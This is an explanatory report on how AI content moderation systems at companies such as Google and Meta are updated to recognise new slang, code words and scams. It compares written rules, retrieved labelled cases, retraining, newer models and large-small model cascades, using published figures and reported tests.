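Search and dictionaries both depend on someone noticing a new term and writing down what it means. Official dictionaries add new terms far too slowly. Kim and colleagues found that the 2026 edition of the standard dictionary included only ten of the 3,463 Korean neologisms recorded between 2020 and 2024.

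Volunteers work faster, but they don't cover everything. When Zhao and colleagues searched Google for explanations of Chinese slang, they collected about 50,000 snippets, many of them advertisements or unrelated text. The good definitions came mostly from a few community-run sites, such as meme wikis. A search tool may therefore depend on whether a few groups of enthusiasts have written about a term. An insult used in a small hostile forum may get an entry much later than a joke from a popular television show.

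None of these experiments measured how long it usually takes before a web search can reveal a new term's meaning. The Korean test gives a rough idea, because the 46 words were only months old and, with search, at least one model could define 37 of them. But the researchers had found many of their recent words through web searches, so words that are hard to find online are probably underrepresented. To measure the delay, researchers could repeat the same searches every week from a term's first appearance and record when the results begin to reveal its meaning.

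Until an explanation of a term appears, a system could look at how people use it. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested this with slang from two extremist forums, Incels and the white supremacist site Stormfront. They asked Llama 3.3 to define 300 terms from each forum and had experts check the answers. For Incels, 44.7% of the definitions were correct when the model received little more than the term, and 90.3% were correct when it received fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term. The fuller instructions named the forum and described its ideology, so the posts account for only part of the improvement, although adding them to those instructions still produced a large gain.

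The figure for Stormfront with ten posts was 73.5%. De Kock and colleagues attribute the lower score to the forum's use of acronyms and symbols. No number of example posts is likely to reveal that "KLASP" stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", but a published glossary can explain it. Usage examples are therefore a better substitute for search when people use a word openly in descriptive sentences than when they use a fixed code.

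Examples can also mislead a model about words with two meanings. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme on these forums, but all ten posts the researchers supplied for it were about actual helicopters. A platform that searched its own recent posts for a new insult could have the same problem, because at first most people would still use the word in its ordinary sense. Searching only posts that users had reported would improve the chances of finding the new meaning, but only after some users had recognized the insult.

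## How companies keep working moderation systems current

Before a live system can act on a new insult or scam, someone has to notice it, decide which rule it breaks, and change and test the system. Nearly everything published about how companies do this, including most of the figures, comes from the companies themselves.

### Google's advertising system

Google's advertising team retrieves stored examples to help a language model classify new ads, much as Class-RAG does for prompts to image generators. The team also gives the model text containing reasoning about the classification. Li and colleagues report that this lets them enforce against a new kind of violation in "O(1) days", which presumably means a few days at most. They don't specify in their abstract when this period begins. If it begins once the team has a batch of examples, it excludes the time taken to notice the problem. They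 also report that the system memorizes and generalizes better than traditional models, but they give no figures for this in the abstract.

Google's earlier models adapted more slowly because they needed vast datasets, according to the trade site PPC Land's account of the company's 2024 ads safety report. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to moderate images without collecting so many examples. The method uses a language model to help describe a violation in words, then flags images whose vectors are close to the description's.

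People still judge ads when the decision depends on context. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* explains that the software either removes an ad or passes it to trained reviewers, whose decisions become training data. Retrieval therefore probably supplements retraining at Google by covering new violations until the next model is trained.

### Retraining only the model that applies the policy

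Retraining is a weaker alternative to retrieval because it is slow. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), at Meta, say in *Summarize, Judge, Refine* that a policy change usually takes weeks, including data collection, labelling and training. They attribute this partly to using one model both to interpret an ad's images, video and text and to apply the policy, because any policy change then requires retraining the whole model.

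Their system uses two models. A content model writes one summary of what an ad promises and another of what the linked page delivers, each 200 to 400 words long. A policy model reads only the summaries and the policy, and decides whether the ad is misleading. In principle, engineers can respond to a new policy by retraining the policy model alone.

They can also create training examples by editing summaries, which is much easier than editing videos. A third model rewrites summaries of real ads to make them misleading, harmless or borderline. In the full version, the content model is also trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. A summary earns a reward if the policy model reaches the right verdict from it.

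Ahmed and colleagues trained the system on about 120,000 ads, most of them labelled by a larger model, and tested it on about 2,000 ads whose labels experts had corrected. The error rates below are calculated from the published recall figures.

| Version | Legitimate ads wrongly blocked | Misleading ads missed | F1 on legitimate ads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model with a prompt, no training | 48% | 3% | .64 |
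| One model, fine-tuned | 26% | 7% | .75 |
| Split system, only the policy model trained | 27% | 7% | .74 |
| The same, with edited summaries added | 26% | 7% | .75 |
| Split system, both models trained over three rounds | 19% | 7% | .79 |
| The same, with no real misleading ads in training | 22% | 6% | .78 |

Retraining only the policy model worked about as well as fine-tuning a single model, which supports splitting the work between two models. But the best results required training the content model too, which sacrifices some of the promised speed. A content model trained to write summaries for one policy may also leave out details that another policy needs.

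The experiment used a single policy throughout, so it didn't test a policy update. Ahmed and colleagues don't report how long it takes to retrain the policy model. They used the same large model for every role and left the savings from a smaller policy model to future work.

The last row of the table is encouraging for new policies, because a platform could start before it had collected any violations. However, the model that edited the summaries worked from a catalogue of known scenarios, so a scam missing from that catalogue might also be missing from the training data.

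The published scores also imply that misleading ads made up about 77% of the test after weighting. If only 5% of a platform's ads were misleading and the error rates stayed the same, the best version would wrongly block about 185 legitimate ads for every 47 misleading ones it caught. That version would be better suited to ads that another check had already marked as suspicious.

New slang could cause a different problem because the policy model sees only the content model's summaries. If the content model paraphrases a code word or translates it literally, the policy model can't match it to a new rule about that word.

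### Retraining with fewer labels

Reinforcement learning may also let companies retrain models with fewer labels. Liu and colleagues at Meta tested it on three moderation tasks built from production data. PPC Land reports that models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands.

If the few hundred posts that Meta's policy writers label at the outset were enough for retraining, engineers could start almost immediately instead of waiting for the expert reviewers' labels. That could save months, though the engineers would need other labelled posts to test the result.

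When a platform changes its policy, its archive still contains verdicts made under the old rules. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent, uses language models to correct those verdicts. After initial training on a small set of new labels mixed with selected old ones, one model writes an argument that an archived ad breaks the new policy, and another writes a defense of the ad. A third model decides using the relevant policy passages, and its decisions guide further training.

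In one example, an ad offered to teach six years of elementary mathematics in 15 days. The defending model described the ad's imagery as a rhetorical device, but the deciding model classified the ad as violating a new restriction on tutoring ads that exploit parents' anxiety. Ji and colleagues report that the system beats ordinary fine-tuning while needing few new labels. One misunderstanding of the policy could produce thousands of wrong labels, so people would still have to check a sample before training.

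### Switching to a newer model

A platform can also wait for a developer to release a model with a later training cutoff. But even the newest models are some months out of date at release, and the gap grows while they are in use. In early December 2026, GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff is seven months old and Claude Haiku 5.5's is about five months old.

The models are less current on slang than these cutoff dates suggest. Models in the Korean tests recognized few of the new words from their cutoff years, so waiting for a newer model is a poor way to respond to last month's slang.

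A company that switches to a new model version also has to recheck every policy, including those unrelated to the new words, because the new version may enforce the same rules differently, as GPT-3.5 did in the Reddit experiment. If the company fine-tuned the old model, it has to repeat that training on the new one.

### Large and small models together

Most platforms can't afford to run their best model on every post. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by researchers at Google, recommend letting small, fast models scan most content and reserving large ones for hard cases, such as sarcasm or complex harassment. They say a large model costs orders of magnitude more per judgment than a small one. They cite a 2023 study of banking queries, which supports the general point but doesn't give a current price for moderation.

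The average cost per post is

cost = c_small + f × c_large

where c_small and c_large are the costs of running each model once and f is the share of posts that the small model forwards. If the large model costs 100 times as much and sees 5% of posts, the average is 6 units, compared with 100 for using the large model on everything.

This arrangement can miss new language because the large model can catch only what the small one forwards. If the small model forwards 30% of posts containing a new code word and the large model catches 90% of those, the system catches 27%. Updating the large model's prompt or case library could raise that to 30% at most. A platform could reduce this risk by also sending the large model a random sample of posts and any that contain unfamiliar words, but the check for unfamiliar words would miss old words with new meanings.

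Google has also saved money by having a language model review fewer ads. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that filters the ads, removes duplicates and groups similar ones. The model reviews one ad from each group, and the system copies its verdict to the rest. Copying applies correct verdicts to more ads, but it also spreads mistakes. If a disguised drug advert is grouped with innocent ones, any single verdict will be wrong for part of the group.

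A small model that takes a policy as input avoids some of this. Chakrabarti and colleagues estimate that CoPE, one such model, is about 1% the size of the leading models, and it runs on a single graphics processor. A platform could give CoPE a new rule and the meaning of any new slang, instead of relying on an older classifier to forward the right posts.

### One update by each route

If dealers on an online marketplace start listing pills as "festival wristbands", the company first has to notice. *RAVEN* (2025) describes a system for reviewing video ads in which reviewers check random samples of published ads for missed violations and new types of violation.

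Random checks are slow to find rare problems. If one in 100,000 listings is a new kind of harmful listing and reviewers check 1,000 random listings a day, they will take about 100 days on average to see the first one. User reports could reveal it much sooner. The update times that companies quote start only after the problem is found.

Once reviewers recognize the pattern, the platform has several options:

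- **Add a written rule.** Policy staff explain the term and the clues that distinguish pills from real wristbands. Engineers add this to the prompt and compare verdicts before and after.
- **Add labelled cases.** Moderators label several different pill listings and some genuine wristband listings. The system can start retrieving them at once. With a vote among cases, as in *Case as Judge*, they may need enough examples to outvote older, harmless ones.
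- **Retrain the policy model.** Engineers add the term to the policy, generate summaries of pill listings and genuine ones, and train only the text model.
- **Retrain the whole classifier.** Moderators collect and label many listings, and engineers train and test a new version.
- **Wait for a newer model.** The platform does nothing until a developer releases a model that has learned the term, then retests all its policies.

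Live search, as in SeTox, could skip the update entirely, but only after someone has explained the term online.

| Route | Reported time | Human work | Computing cost per post | Main new risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written rule | No measured figure | Write and test the rule | Rises with the length of the prompt | Changed verdicts under other rules |
| Labelled cases | Minutes to hours for a library change (Class-RAG); days for enforcement (Google Ads) | Find and label varied examples | A search, usually plus a model that reads the examples | False alarms on similar harmless posts |
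| Policy model only | No measured figure | Revise the policy and check generated examples | Two models per post | Summaries that omit the crucial detail |
| Whole classifier | Weeks (Ahmed and colleagues) | Collect and label hundreds to tens of thousands of posts | Little change | Worse performance on older violations |
| Newer general model | About one to eight months behind at release | Retest every policy | Depends on the model | Stricter or more lenient enforcement |

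The reported times are not directly comparable, because the figure for Class-RAG covers only a change to the library, while the weeks quoted for retraining include collecting and labelling data.

Every route also needs testing, which sets a minimum time for a careful update. If the revised system makes no mistakes on 300 genuine wristband listings, the platform can conclude only that the system's false alarm rate on such listings is probably below 1%. Even this small test would take about a week at the pace of Meta's expert reviewers. A platform facing a dangerous scam might reasonably release the update sooner and have people review the listings it flags.

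A written rule or a few labelled cases seems the best first response to a single new code word. Retraining makes more sense once the platform has collected many changes, because a longer prompt makes each post more expensive to check and a growing library of cases needs more upkeep. Kath and colleagues similarly recommend updating a retrieval index instead of fully retraining the model when new slurs appear, though they did not test how well this works.

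### Meta's move to language models

In July 2026, Neumann and colleagues wrote that platforms did not yet widely let language models moderate on their own, because of cost, bias and weaker performance in languages other than English. But Meta is moving quickly in that direction. In March, it announced that it would rely less on outside moderation firms while testing tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

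By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, according to unnamed sources who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, summarized that report and added that human review of some types of content might fall by more than 90%. Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, goes further by applying the 90% figure to staff rather than to human review of some types of content.

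Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes slang as one of the new systems' strengths, including code words and emoji meanings that change quickly or vary by region. Its example is a useful detection that does not involve slang. The software identified a fake sporting goods store from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, is less optimistic. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it lists coded language, sarcasm and humor among the things language models handle poorly. The board has had confidential access to Meta's new system and has called for more open data on performance. Neither organization gives an accuracy figure for new slang in these statements.

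In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's software was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users often could appeal only to more AI. In March, Meta had said that people would make the final decision on such appeals. The trade site Search Engine Land reported that some British and American advertisers received bulk notices from Google that their ads had been disapproved, although the advertisers could find no violation. Neither kind of complaint shows that outdated knowledge was the cause.

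### What company figures leave out

Meta reports several successes from early tests. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports of prominent people being impersonated fell by 80%. The scam figure doesn't include the attempts the system missed, and the drop in user reports could partly reflect a change in how active impersonators were or how often users filed reports.

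Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* credits its Gemini models with helping to catch over 99% of policy-violating ads in 2025 before anyone saw them, and with cutting wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80%. But Google can count only the violations it eventually recognizes. If an ad uses a code word that nobody at the company has noticed, Google won't count it as either caught or missed. The 99% figure could therefore stay high even if the system were falling behind on new language.

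A comparison group makes such claims easier to interpret. *RAVEN++* (2025), a later version of the video-ad system, reports an A/B test, in which a platform runs different versions on live traffic at the same time.

| Version | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older small models | .711 | .668 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | .800 | .787 |
| RAVEN | .821 | .803 |
| RAVEN++ | .873 | .847 |

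RAVEN++ also trains on difficult cases that reviewers find in live traffic. This may explain some of its advantage over RAVEN, but the training method changed too, and the scores don't separate new kinds of violation from familiar ones. The test is therefore weak evidence that regular updates keep RAVEN++ current, though it is good evidence that the system works better overall than RAVEN.

To measure how much updates help, a platform could keep a frozen copy of its system and run it in the background on the same posts as the updated version, without acting on its decisions. To compare the two versions, reviewers would only need to label the posts on which they disagreed. Sorting those posts by when each slang term or tactic first appeared would show whether the updates helped mainly with new material. To find harmful posts that both versions missed, reviewers would still need to check a random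 sample of the posts that neither flagged.
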